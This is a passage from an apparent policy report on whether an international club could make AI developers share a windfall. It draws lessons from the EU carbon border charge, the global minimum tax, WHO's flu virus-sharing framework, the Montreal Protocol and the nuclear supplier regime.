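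The United States has about 4% of the world's people and would receive about $10 billion from the fund. With a 10% chance of winning, its net cost would be $15 billion, so a $10 billion loss from exclusion would not be enough to make it join. With a more realistic 50% chance, its net cost would be $115 billion. A generous fund could persuade populous countries with strong AI industries to join, but it would give much less incentive to the country where the money is most likely to be made.

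### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

A country that pays to cut carbon also benefits from the cut. In Nordhaus's example, the United States avoids an extra $3.4 billion of climate damage each year by joining. A sharing payment, by contrast, moves money from the winner to everyone else. The winner gets back only its own share of the fund, so nearly all of its reason to pay has to come from the club.

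Two things make sharing somewhat easier, though. Before anyone knows who will win, a sharing commitment works like insurance, because a country pays if it wins and receives money if it loses. A cautious government might accept that even if it expected to pay slightly more than it would receive. A sharing club can also refuse to pay outsiders, whereas a climate club can't stop them from benefiting from a cooler planet.

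Dividing money is another difficulty. Nordhaus left payments between members out of his model because he thought they would make clubs unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally, and a majority can change the split. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but a majority can replace any new split in the same way. A sharing club mostly divides money, so this objection seems serious.

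Dutta and Mateen (2025) reached a more hopeful result. In their model, a climate club without transfers has at most three members, but payments from members to non-members can raise membership to half of all countries. If non-members can make payments too, every country may join. The results don't apply directly to a windfall fund, but they suggest that transfers don't necessarily undermine a club. Setting the formula before anyone joins and making it hard to change would give a majority less room to rewrite it.

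The penalties also differ in what they cost the countries that impose them. The tariffs in these climate models are profitable for those countries, at least at low rates. But a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale, and a country that bans a foreign AI system has to use a worse or more expensive one. This makes it harder to meet Nordhaus's third condition, that penalising outsiders should be cheap.

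Timing may be the most serious problem. A carbon price and the tariff on countries that don't charge one both apply every year, but a sharing duty might not require a large payment for a decade. Nordhaus's 2015 model covers only one period, though his later *Climate Club Futures* extends the approach to many.

The developer with a 2% chance of winning joined because its expected payment of $5 billion was less than the $10 billion it would lose by being excluded. If it wins, it owes $250 billion a year, while leaving the club still costs it $10 billion, so it would save $240 billion a year by breaking its promise. Exclusion might cost it even less by then if it already had the chips it needed or could make its own. The threat of exclusion would therefore no longer be enough to make it pay when the first large payment came due.

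In this example, a winner with profits of 2% of world output would earn $2.4 trillion a year. If more than about a tenth of that came from member countries, losing those markets would cost it more than the $250 billion duty. But the members would have to give up an AI system that their companies and hospitals might depend on, which could give the winner leverage over them. It could refuse to pay and wait to see whether they cut off its sales.

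### Taking security in advance

The club could ask developers for something valuable when they join, while exclusion would still hurt them. One option, which O'Keefe and colleagues also considered, is equity. The fund would own shares in a developer from the day the developer joined. If the developer later made $2.4 trillion a year in profit, a stake of about 10.4% would entitle the fund to roughly $250 billion of it. The developer would make no separate payment, so it could not keep the money just by leaving the club.

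Ordinary shares would give the fund the same fraction of small profits as of large ones, which makes them expensive for a developer that never earns a windfall. The fund could instead hold shares that pay out only when profits exceed a high threshold. With either kind, the fund would need protection against the developer moving its profits to another company or issuing so many new shares that the fund's stake becomes tiny. The developer's home government could also stop payments to foreign shareholders or take over the company. The fund would be safer if the company holding the valuable assets were incorporated in a member country, but a leading developer's government is unlikely to welcome that.

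Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds money or other assets and hands them to the fund if the developer breaks its promise. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth at least $240 billion to remove the temptation to break the promise, and that covers only one year. Hardly any developer could set aside that much, and one with a 2% chance of winning would have no reason to do so.

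A smaller deposit could still secure smaller duties, though not the sharing of the windfall itself. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a climate fund that members pay into when they join and that refunds them according to how well they perform. An AI club could similarly return a developer's deposit in stages as the developer opened its accounts to auditors and made modest yearly contributions.

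Security also changes who joins. Without it, a developer with a 10% chance of winning could sign, enjoy access for years and plan to leave if it won. Signing would cost it almost nothing, so its signature would be little evidence that it meant to pay. If the club demanded shares at the start, that developer would have to count the full $25 billion expected cost and would stay out. A club that took proper security would probably have fewer members, but their promises would be more credible.

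## Did carbon charges and minimum taxes bring outsiders in?

Two schemes already put pressure on countries that never agreed to them. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods abroad, and a large group of countries taxes multinational companies that pay too little tax elsewhere. Both schemes give outside governments a reason to change their own laws, as an AI sharing club would try to do. They are not quite the club Nordhaus modelled, because they charge companies for particular activities and do not penalise the rest of a country's trade.

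### What an importer pays for a tonne of steel

European factories pay for their emissions through a trading system that requires them to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts a matching charge on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to start reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charges began on 1 January 2026.

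An importer that brings in more than 50 tonnes of these goods a year has to establish how much greenhouse gas their production released. *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (Triplicane, Cosbey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the importer can use either verified figures from the foreign plant or default values published by the EU. For most goods, the defaults carry a mark-up of 10% in 2026, rising to 30% in 2028, so a producer with fairly low emissions has good reason to supply verified figures.

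The importer then buys a certificate for each tonne of emissions it has to cover. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers must hand over those for 2026 by 30 September 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). So in late 2026, importers owe money that none of them has paid yet. The penalty for missing certificates is €100 a tonne, according to the legal-news site Mondaq.

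The charge on a tonne of steel follows a formula set out in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*:

**charge = (emissions − benchmark × phase-in factor) × certificate price − carbon price already paid**

The benchmark gives importers a discount equivalent to the one European steelmakers get by still receiving many of their allowances free. The phase-in factor falls from 97.5% in 2026 to zero by 2034 as the free allowances disappear.

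As an illustration in round numbers, suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes. The discount covers 1.365 tonnes, which leaves 0.635 tonnes to pay for. The certificate price for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36, according to the Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates*, so the importer would pay €47.85. If it had to use a default value of 2 tonnes plus the 10% mark-up, it would pay €62.93.

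What happens next depends on whether the exporting country has a carbon price of its own:

| | No carbon price at home | €10 a tonne at home | €10 a tonne, but 90% of allowances free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the home government | €0 | €20.00 | €2.00 |
| Paid to the EU | €47.85 | €27.85 | €45.85 |
| Total | €47.85 | €47.85 | €47.85 |

The total bill on exports to Europe is the same in every column. A foreign government that introduces a carbon price keeps some of the money that would otherwise go to the EU. If the certificate price stayed the same, the charge on the same tonne of steel would rise to €150.72 in 2034, when the discount is gone.

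The EU finished the rules for this deduction only in November 2026. The recognised schemes include those of China, India, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026). Only money that producers have paid counts, so the free allowances in the last column earn no deduction. The foreign scheme must cover goods sold at home as well as exports.

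This last condition makes the bargain much less attractive to a foreign treasury. Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, cited estimates that exports to the EU commonly make up only 1% to 6% of a foreign industry's output. A government therefore has to put a carbon price on all of its steel to keep the revenue from the small share exported to the EU.

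### Did other countries start pricing carbon?

Carbon pricing spread outside the EU after the EU announced its carbon border charge in 2019. Fischer and Mehling counted 32 carbon taxes and trading systems outside the EU that year and 57 by August 2025. In its report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), the European Commission called the charge a catalyst for this growth. But the Commission designed the charge, and the increase alone doesn't show what caused it. China, for example, announced its national carbon market in 2017, before the EU had proposed the charge.

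Better evidence comes from *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel that covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. It compares countries by how much of their trade the charge would affect. More exposed countries announced significantly more carbon pricing policies after 2019. On average, each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2%.

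The effect is real but fairly small, since few countries are heavily exposed. Triplicane and colleagues listed only nine countries whose sales of covered goods to the EU make up at least 5% of their total exports. Montenegro came first at 26.5%, mostly because of electricity. Six of the nine, including Serbia and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership and would eventually have to adopt the EU's emissions trading system anyway. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the charge from the effect of seeking membership.

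Serbia is probably the clearest case of a country responding to the charge, though it is also one of those six candidates. On 1 January 2026, the day the European charges began, it introduced a tax on its own industrial emissions and another on carbon-intensive imports. These taxes cover nearly the same goods as the European charges.

Türkiye is a more puzzling case. It ratified the Paris climate agreement in 2021, a few months after the European plans appeared, and passed its first climate law in 2025, with an emissions trading system to follow. *Between Challenges and Opportunities* (Beaufils and Gallé, 2026) uses a trade model to estimate the charge's effect on the Turkish economy. It finds that Turkish iron and steel output would rise by 1.3%, because much of the country's steel is made from recycled scrap and is cleaner than its competitors'. A Turkish carbon price would cost households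 more than the European charge, unless the government returned the revenue to them.

Beaufils and Gallé concluded that the charge alone did not make a strong economic case for the Turkish system. They suggested that the government also wanted the revenue and the diplomatic standing that comes with a serious climate policy. Türkiye was due to host the UN climate conference in autumn 2026. It seems that the charge started the debate but that other motives explain much of the government's support for the system.

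The small size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. *The EU's CBAM* (Dolphin and Ferrucci, 2026) estimates that it adds 0.04% to the average cost of what non-EU countries export to the EU, and at most 1.2% for any one country. Costs this low seem unlikely to have persuaded governments to tax their whole steel industry. Expectations may have mattered more, since a government writing a climate law in 2025 could reasonably have guessed that the charge would grow. On 1 December 2026, the EU reached a provisional deal to add 417 product categories from 2028, according to *EU carbon levy set to cover 417 more products* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

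Companies can also avoid the charge without getting cleaner. *Even the Announcement Matters*, a World Bank study by Aytun, Berg and colleagues (2026), found that in the short run Turkish exporters mainly switched to other markets and did little to upgrade their production. An AI developer facing a charge in member countries could respond similarly if enough of its customers were elsewhere.

Poorer countries and North America hardly responded to the EU's carbon border charge. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) attributes the poorer countries' weak response to limited administrative and fiscal capacity. Canada already had an industrial carbon price but weakened it considerably in May 2026. US senators have proposed border charges, but Congress has passed none, and the country still has no national carbon price. American goods make up about 4.5% of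 the imports that the EU charge covers, and these goods are a tiny share of US exports.

### Who asked to be let off

The Commission acknowledged complaints from developing countries that the charge makes no exception for their products. India pressed hardest, but its trade agreement with the EU, concluded in January 2026, gave it no exemption. The agreement was the first to include an annex on the carbon charge. It gave India technical talks, a promise of help with cleaner industry, and a clause requiring the EU to offer India any flexibility it grants another country, on terms no less favourable. The dispute continued, and in November Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) still raised the prospect of a trade war. Russia went further and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

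The United States also asked for special treatment. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the Commission noted American concerns about smaller firms and undertook to work on further flexibilities. Under the clause in the Indian agreement, India can claim any flexibility the United States obtains, so the EU gives up more by granting one. An AI club could copy this clause. If every member had the right to the best terms given to anyone, they could all claim any special deal offered to one powerful state, which would give the club's negotiators a good reason to refuse it.

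The reliable way for a country to avoid the charge is to adopt the same carbon price. Switzerland is exempt because its emissions trading system is linked to the European one, and the United Kingdom is negotiating a similar link.

The EU earlier tried to make international airlines pay for their emissions, but retreated after this caused a diplomatic row (Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, 2024, *The European Union's CBAM*). The charge on steel has lasted longer, perhaps because it costs the strongest outsiders so little. The minimum tax threatened to cost the United States much more.

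### How the minimum tax reaches companies whose home country has not joined

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to make large multinational companies pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Officials call it Pillar Two, because it was the second half of a wider tax deal negotiated through the OECD. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% in some country, another tax makes up the difference, and three rules determine who collects it:

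- *The local top-up tax.* The country where the group reports the profit can collect the shortfall itself.
- *The income inclusion rule.* If that country does not, the parent company's home country collects it from the parent.
- *The undertaxed profits rule.* If neither does, other countries where the group has staff or property collect it between them.

The last of these rules lets members tax a group whose home state has stayed out. Each country that uses the rule gets a share of the shortfall, based half on the group's employees and half on its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. It collects its share by refusing tax deductions to the group's local subsidiary, or by an equivalent adjustment.

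Suppose an American group earns $10 billion at home and pays 11% tax on it. Leaving aside an allowance for payroll and tangible assets, the shortfall from the 15% minimum is 4% of the profit, or $400 million. Suppose also that, of the countries where the group operates, only Germany and Japan have the rule. Germany has 70% of the group's employees in the two countries and 50% of its assets, so it collects the average, 60%, or $240 million, and Japan collects the other $160 million. The group owes the $400 million even though it earned the profit in the United States, which never adopted the tax.

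If Japan dropped the rule, Germany would collect the whole $400 million. Because a member that stops enforcing gives up revenue to the others, the rule largely solves the problem Trager and colleagues tried to address with their certificates, that each member would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. The company can escape only by leaving every country that uses the rule. Its home government can also end the foreign claims by taxing the profit at 15% itself and keep the money.

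Low-tax countries appear to have followed this logic. Ireland and Switzerland introduced local top-up taxes in 2024, and Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2025. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups. Most of these governments had signed the 2021 agreement, so they were not complete outsiders, but they had competed for business with low taxes for decades. Kenya and Nigeria did not sign in 2021, and both later passed 15% minimum taxes. They may have wanted the revenue anyway, but the wider scheme made it safer to collect, because a multinational could no longer save much by moving its profits to a country with lower taxes.

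Large economies were under less pressure. China and India had still not enacted the tax at the start of 2026.

### How the United States got out of two of the three rules

The Biden administration helped negotiate the 2021 agreement, but Congress never put it into law. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States and ordered officials to look into countries whose taxes singled out American companies.

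The House of Representatives then included a retaliatory tax, a new section 899 of the tax code, in the budget bill it passed in May 2025. The tax would have raised American rates on investors and companies from any country that used the undertaxed profits rule or certain other taxes, such as a digital services tax. Rates on income such as dividends from American shares would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal rate. Congress's tax analysts expected the tax to raise about $116 billion over ten years.

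The proposed tax targeted American investments, which European, Canadian and British investors could not easily give up. A German pension fund, for example, can't replace the American stock market with another of the same size. The tax would have hurt the United States too, by discouraging foreign investment, but countries in the minimum tax agreement had to take seriously the chance that Congress would enact it.

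On 28 June 2025 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, announced an understanding that would exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on both their domestic and their foreign profits. In return, Congress removed section 899 from the bill before it became law on 4 July.

The wider group of 147 countries and territories that runs the tax deal turned this into detailed rules on 5 January 2026. The exemption applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Any country can ask for it if its own tax system passes certain tests, but initially only the United States had qualified. Local top-up taxes still apply in full to American corporate groups.

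Temporary relief from the undertaxed profits rule had protected profits earned in any home country with a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, and the American federal rate is 21%. For most companies that relief ran out at the end of 2025, just as the exemption began. The rule therefore hardly affected profits that American companies earned at home, and nobody knows whether Congress would have adopted the minimum tax if Germany and Japan had collected the money for a few years.

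There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The United States already had a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, which Congress raised in the same July 2025 law, and a separate 15% minimum on the reported profits of its very largest companies. American officials could fairly say that the country was not a tax haven. But the international rules apply to each country separately, while the American tax on foreign profits applies to a company's foreign income as a whole, so high taxes in France can make up for low taxes in the Cayman Islands.

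### What carries over to AI

Where there is evidence, smaller partners adjusted to both schemes. Serbia taxed its emissions, and Bermuda taxed its companies. The United States adopted no national carbon price and asked for easier terms on a charge that barely affected it. It also negotiated an exemption from the part of the minimum tax that could have applied to its companies' domestic profits. This is bad news for a sharing club, which would need US agreement most because the most capable AI systems on the market in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

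A version of the undertaxed profits rule would otherwise suit AI well. Members could work out what a developer should have paid into a common fund from its worldwide profit and divide the job of collecting any shortfall, without banning its products or going without its models. But the United States has just forced its allies to give up this device, when the dispute was only over a top-up to 15%. It would have far more reason to fight a sharing duty of $250 billion on the winner in the earlier example, which earns $2.4 trillion a year.

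One episode can't show that the United States would always win, though. In 2025 its allies were also negotiating over tariffs and depended on American military support in Europe, so they had reasons to settle that had little to do with tax. They would also have more at stake in a real windfall. Germany can tolerate losing some top-up tax, but it might hold out longer if AI had taken over much of the work that its income taxes now depend on. An American government also agreed to the minimum tax in 2021, when it was already fairly clear who would win and lose.

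Governments that go along with the carbon charge or the minimum tax also get to keep the revenue, as Serbia does with its carbon tax and Bermuda with its corporate tax. A sharing club would mostly lack this incentive, because the winner's home state would have to send the money abroad. If an AI club deducted any tax that the developer had already paid at home, as the EU does with carbon prices, the United States could satisfy the club by taxing its own AI companies and keeping all the revenue. To prevent this, the club would have to deduct only payments into the common fund, but then the home state would gain no revenue by cooperating. A compromise might let the home state keep part of the money, at the cost of a smaller fund.

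Defenders of the January 2026 package can point out that much of the minimum tax survived. An American company that reports profits in Ireland or Singapore still owes at least 15% there, leaving aside the allowance for payroll and assets, and the United States accepted this. A club could build on that precedent, because it suggests the United States will tolerate taxes on what its companies earn abroad even when it rejects taxes on what they earn at home.

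How much this would raise from an AI windfall depends on where the developer reports its profits. If the winning developer reported a tenth of its $2.4 trillion annual profit in member countries that had been taxing it at 5%, local top-up taxes would raise about $24 billion a year. That is a large sum, but less than a tenth of the $250 billion duty, and it would go to the countries where the company reported its profits. Kenya would get nothing from a top-up tax in Ireland unless Ireland had also promised to share the revenue.

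## Has access ever been exchanged for a promise to share?

In the closest precedent, vaccine makers have since 2011 received samples of dangerous flu viruses in return for signing contracts to supply vaccines or other help in a pandemic. The ozone and nuclear treaties are older and much larger bargains over access, but they mainly secured promises to stop doing something. The carbon charge and the minimum tax mostly let governments keep the money they raised, so neither tested whether outsiders would agree to give something away.

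### Flu viruses in return for vaccines

A manufacturer needs the virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to make a vaccine against a new flu strain. The countries where people fall ill send samples through a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia, which had many human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its samples. Its government objected that foreign companies were using Indonesian viruses to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

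WHO's members began working on a solution that May but had not finished when the H1N1 flu pandemic began in 2009. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine. The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) concluded that the pandemic strengthened the case for linking prompt virus sharing to the benefits that follow from it.

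The members adopted the resulting bargain in May 2011, in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011). A country that sends a virus to the network consents to the laboratories passing it on, but a company can have it only under a standard contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of these six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it;
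- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- grant licences without charging royalties.

The 10% figures are negotiable between 5% and 20%. Companies that make other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar list, while universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing. A recipient normally can't pass the virus to anyone who hasn't signed. If talks fail to settle a dispute, it goes to binding arbitration.

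Like the Windfall Clause, the vaccine commitments are set as a percentage of whatever the company ends up making, so nobody has to predict how bad the pandemic will be or which company will have the best vaccine.

Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. The framework set their total contribution at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. The total is $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, and WHO divides it among companies by type and capacity. Most of the money pays for preparation, such as better laboratories in poorer countries.

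Collecting the companies' contributions has taken some effort. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that companies were slow to pay and wanted an audit. But they have paid $350 million so far, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. If they were billed $28 million every year from 2012 to 2025, the total would be $392 million, so they seem to have paid most of it. That is mildly encouraging for an AI club that asked its members for small yearly contributions.

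WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 agreements with vaccine and antiviral makers, two with makers of diagnostic tests and 76 with research institutions. Of the research institutions, 29 offered contributions that were not required. The anniversary page puts the total at more than 100 contracts. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. If companies made a billion vaccine doses in the first months of a pandemic, WHO would have about 110 million to distribute, though it might have to buy some of them.

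Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, called the framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. The contracts and yearly payments do function, but the promise to supply vaccines is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The contracts did not apply to Covid-19, which is caused by a coronavirus.

In spring 2021, India held back most of its Covid vaccine exports while its own cases soared, and the international programme supplying poorer countries lost its main source of doses. A flu vaccine maker that owed WHO a tenth of its output could likewise find that its government would not let the doses leave. WHO could take the company to arbitration, but an award two years later would come too late to help. It could also refuse to supply the company with viruses, but that would delay a vaccine everybody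 needed. A sharing club could face the same difficulty if its members depended on the winner's AI.

The viruses may also be losing their value as leverage. The framework's contracts cover physical samples and genetic material taken from them. For sequence data, which the framework treats separately, members agreed only that laboratories should share it quickly and that WHO should consult further on how to handle it. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence needs the sample less, and so has less reason to sign a contract. Chips could also become weaker leverage if developers learned to train advanced AI with far fewer of them.

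### The attempt to extend the bargain after Covid

After Covid, WHO's members tried to agree on a similar exchange for other diseases. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the exchange to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" that they had not yet written.

The main text already fixes some of the terms. Under article 12, in the version that WHO put to its assembly, each "participating manufacturer" would sign a binding contract covering vaccines, treatments and tests. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its production available to WHO as it was produced. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest for sale at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 5 million and reserve up to another 5 million for sale. WHO would distribute the doses according to risk and need.

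These terms are stricter than those for flu, where a vaccine maker can offer licences or antivirals instead of donating vaccine. But the agreement leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex. If a company can use the samples and data without becoming one, the duty is nearly voluntary.

Much of the dispute is about that link. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 talks wanted standard contracts with drug companies, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The African group wants regional centres to keep control of the data and companies to sign before they see it. The European Union opposes standard contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it was normal to want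 to know what each side had committed to.

The European side reasonably argues that paperwork could slow research in the first weeks of an outbreak. Signing contracts well in advance would address most of that concern. The developing countries' worry seems stronger, because once a company has the data, those countries have nothing left to withhold.

The financial terms are also unsettled. A table of proposals from the South Centre (2025), a think tank for developing countries, included a yearly payment from anyone earning revenue through the system, set as a percentage of that revenue. Indonesia proposed defining an affordable price as the verified cost of production plus a limited percentage margin. The percentages for the payment and the margin were still blank.

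The annex was due in May 2026, and the deadline is now May 2027. Nine rounds of talks had failed to produce it by mid-November, although negotiators reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). In September, negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network.

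The Pandemic Agreement cannot bind anyone until its annex is ready. Under the resolution adopting the agreement, it will open for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts the annex (WHO, 2025). It then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, home of some of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

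The negotiators are making their promises before the next pandemic, as a sharing commitment requires, but they already have a good idea of who will give and who will receive. Europe has large vaccine companies, while most African countries have none. Nobody knows which company will have the best vaccine next time, but this uncertainty gives a company more reason to sign than it gives the company's government. States negotiating over AI in late 2026 are in much the same position, since most of them know they have no leading developer.

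### The trade ban and the fund in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty that got outsiders to join. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight, so the treaty's parties agreed to phase them down. As with carbon emissions, each country had a reason to let the others stop first.

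Article 4 required parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. Soon afterwards, parties also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-parties. A non-party could escape the bans if it gave the parties data showing that it followed the treaty's rules anyway. A non-party's access therefore depended on its conduct, much as the European Union now gives credit for a foreign carbon price.

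The negotiators had also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. The parties decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. That is a discouraging precedent for the proposal by Trager and colleagues to refuse products merely designed with uncertified AI.

The treaty also came to rely on payments to developing countries. The 1987 text gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out. In 1990, the parties agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund, to which richer members contribute roughly in line with their United Nations dues. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory spends $3 million on new equipment and would have spent $1 million of that anyway, the fund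 can pay the other $2 million.

The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a proposal put to a vote needs a majority in each group to pass. An AI fund could adopt the same rule to prevent either payers or recipients from changing the formula alone.

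| Year | Membership |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign on the first day |
| 1989 | The treaty takes effect with 29 countries and the European Community |
| 2009 | Every member of the United Nations has joined |
| 2026 | 198 parties |

Scholars disagree about how much of this growth to credit to the trade ban. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the ban was essential because it took away the profit from staying out. He thought the threat was credible because members had their own reason to stop CFC production from moving to non-members. Barrett thought the payments mattered too, since they made joining worthwhile for poorer countries.

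The timing partly supports the view that money mattered more than the trade ban. China and India knew about the ban in 1987 but joined only after the parties had promised a fund. However, the ban did not start to take effect until 1990, so the dates fit both explanations. South Korea, a growing exporter of refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992 and is a better example of the ban's influence. The ban probably mattered most to exporters like South Korea, and the fund to large developing countries that could make CFCs for their own markets.

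Rich countries had their own reasons to start cutting CFCs. American officials expected the health benefits to exceed the costs many times over, even if the United States acted alone. Chemical companies such as DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes. A country that shares an AI windfall gets no comparable benefit.

A later amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, offers some evidence about how the United States responds to this kind of pressure. It cuts hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, and from 2033 it bans trade in them with countries that have not accepted it. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, after manufacturers had warned that they would lose export markets if the country stayed out. So an access condition can help bring in even the United States, at least when its own companies want to join. But with an AI sharing duty,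 the companies with the most to lose abroad would also be the ones that had to pay.

The trade ban also enforced the phase-out much better than it enforced payments to the fund. Several former Soviet states fell years behind on their contributions but kept their membership. Contributions have totaled only several billion dollars since 1991, whereas the winner in the earlier example would owe $250 billion every year. A club that copied the Montreal Protocol would have to ban trade with members that did not pay, which the protocol's parties never did.

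### Nuclear technology in return for inspections

Chips for Peace borrows some of its structure from the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards (inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency) to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, article IV gives them a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

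Only a few countries could export reactors or enriched uranium, but the early controls on these exports were loose. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its guidelines have generally required buyers other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones.

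The promise to share was much less specific than the promise to accept inspections. Article IV sets no amount, date or price, and the atomic agency's technical help depends largely on voluntary contributions. Some members have still benefited. South Korea built its nuclear industry on imported reactors and now exports its own, and many poorer states have received help with cancer treatment and crop breeding. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly complained at treaty conferences that suppliers unduly restrict exports to its members.

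The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), studied civilian nuclear agreements and found that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A recipient that felt cheated had little recourse. Inspectors could report a state that broke its safeguards, and suppliers could cut it off, but no agency could order a supplier to sell a reactor. The recipient's main threat was to leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, and few states wanted the isolation that followed.

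The flu framework gave recipients a stronger position, because the countries that wanted vaccines also controlled the virus samples. A club based on AI chips would be more like the nuclear bargain, because the likely payers would control the chip supply. Countries hoping to receive part of a windfall would need another source of leverage, most likely access to their own markets.

Even the nuclear suppliers relaxed their terms when a large enough customer wanted different ones. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In a deal with the United States, it offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its halt on testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to exempt India from the rule that safeguards must cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The group decides by consensus, and Austria,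 Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to drop their objections.

Supporters could fairly say that the exemption put more Indian reactors under inspection. The American government also wanted India as a partner against China, and several suppliers hoped to sell it reactors. But India gained access to the world nuclear market while keeping its weapons and leaving eight power reactors uninspected. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up weapons, or the option of building them, to qualify for that access.

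Other countries soon asked for similar exemptions, including Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty. Pakistan did not get one, but China went ahead with two more reactors there, saying that an agreement from before China joined the group in 2004 already covered them. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, so the other suppliers could object but could not stop the sale.

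An AI club would face the same temptation, since its companies would most want to sell to the outsider with the largest market, which is also the outsider the club most needs to bind. A best-terms clause like the one in India's trade agreement with the European Union would discourage such an exemption. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group had had such a rule, its members would have had to offer Pakistan the same terms as India, and they might well have refused both.

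## Could sales in member markets carry a duty to share?

A government can decide on its own who sells in its market, so a club could probably use this lever soonest. It could set an access condition, under which a developer could sell AI in member countries only after signing up to the sharing duty. Alternatively, it could let any developer sell there but charge non-signatories a levy equal to what a signatory would owe on the same sales.

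Members could collect the levy without giving up any product, whereas an access condition works only if they are really prepared to ban one.

### Working out the bill

Members would start with the profit of the whole corporate group, including every subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended the same for the Windfall Clause, so that a company could not escape by moving its earnings to an affiliate that had never signed. Members would apply the clause's rates to that worldwide profit, then take the fraction that matches their share of the group's sales:

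**levy = duty on worldwide profit × (sales to customers in the club ÷ worldwide sales)**

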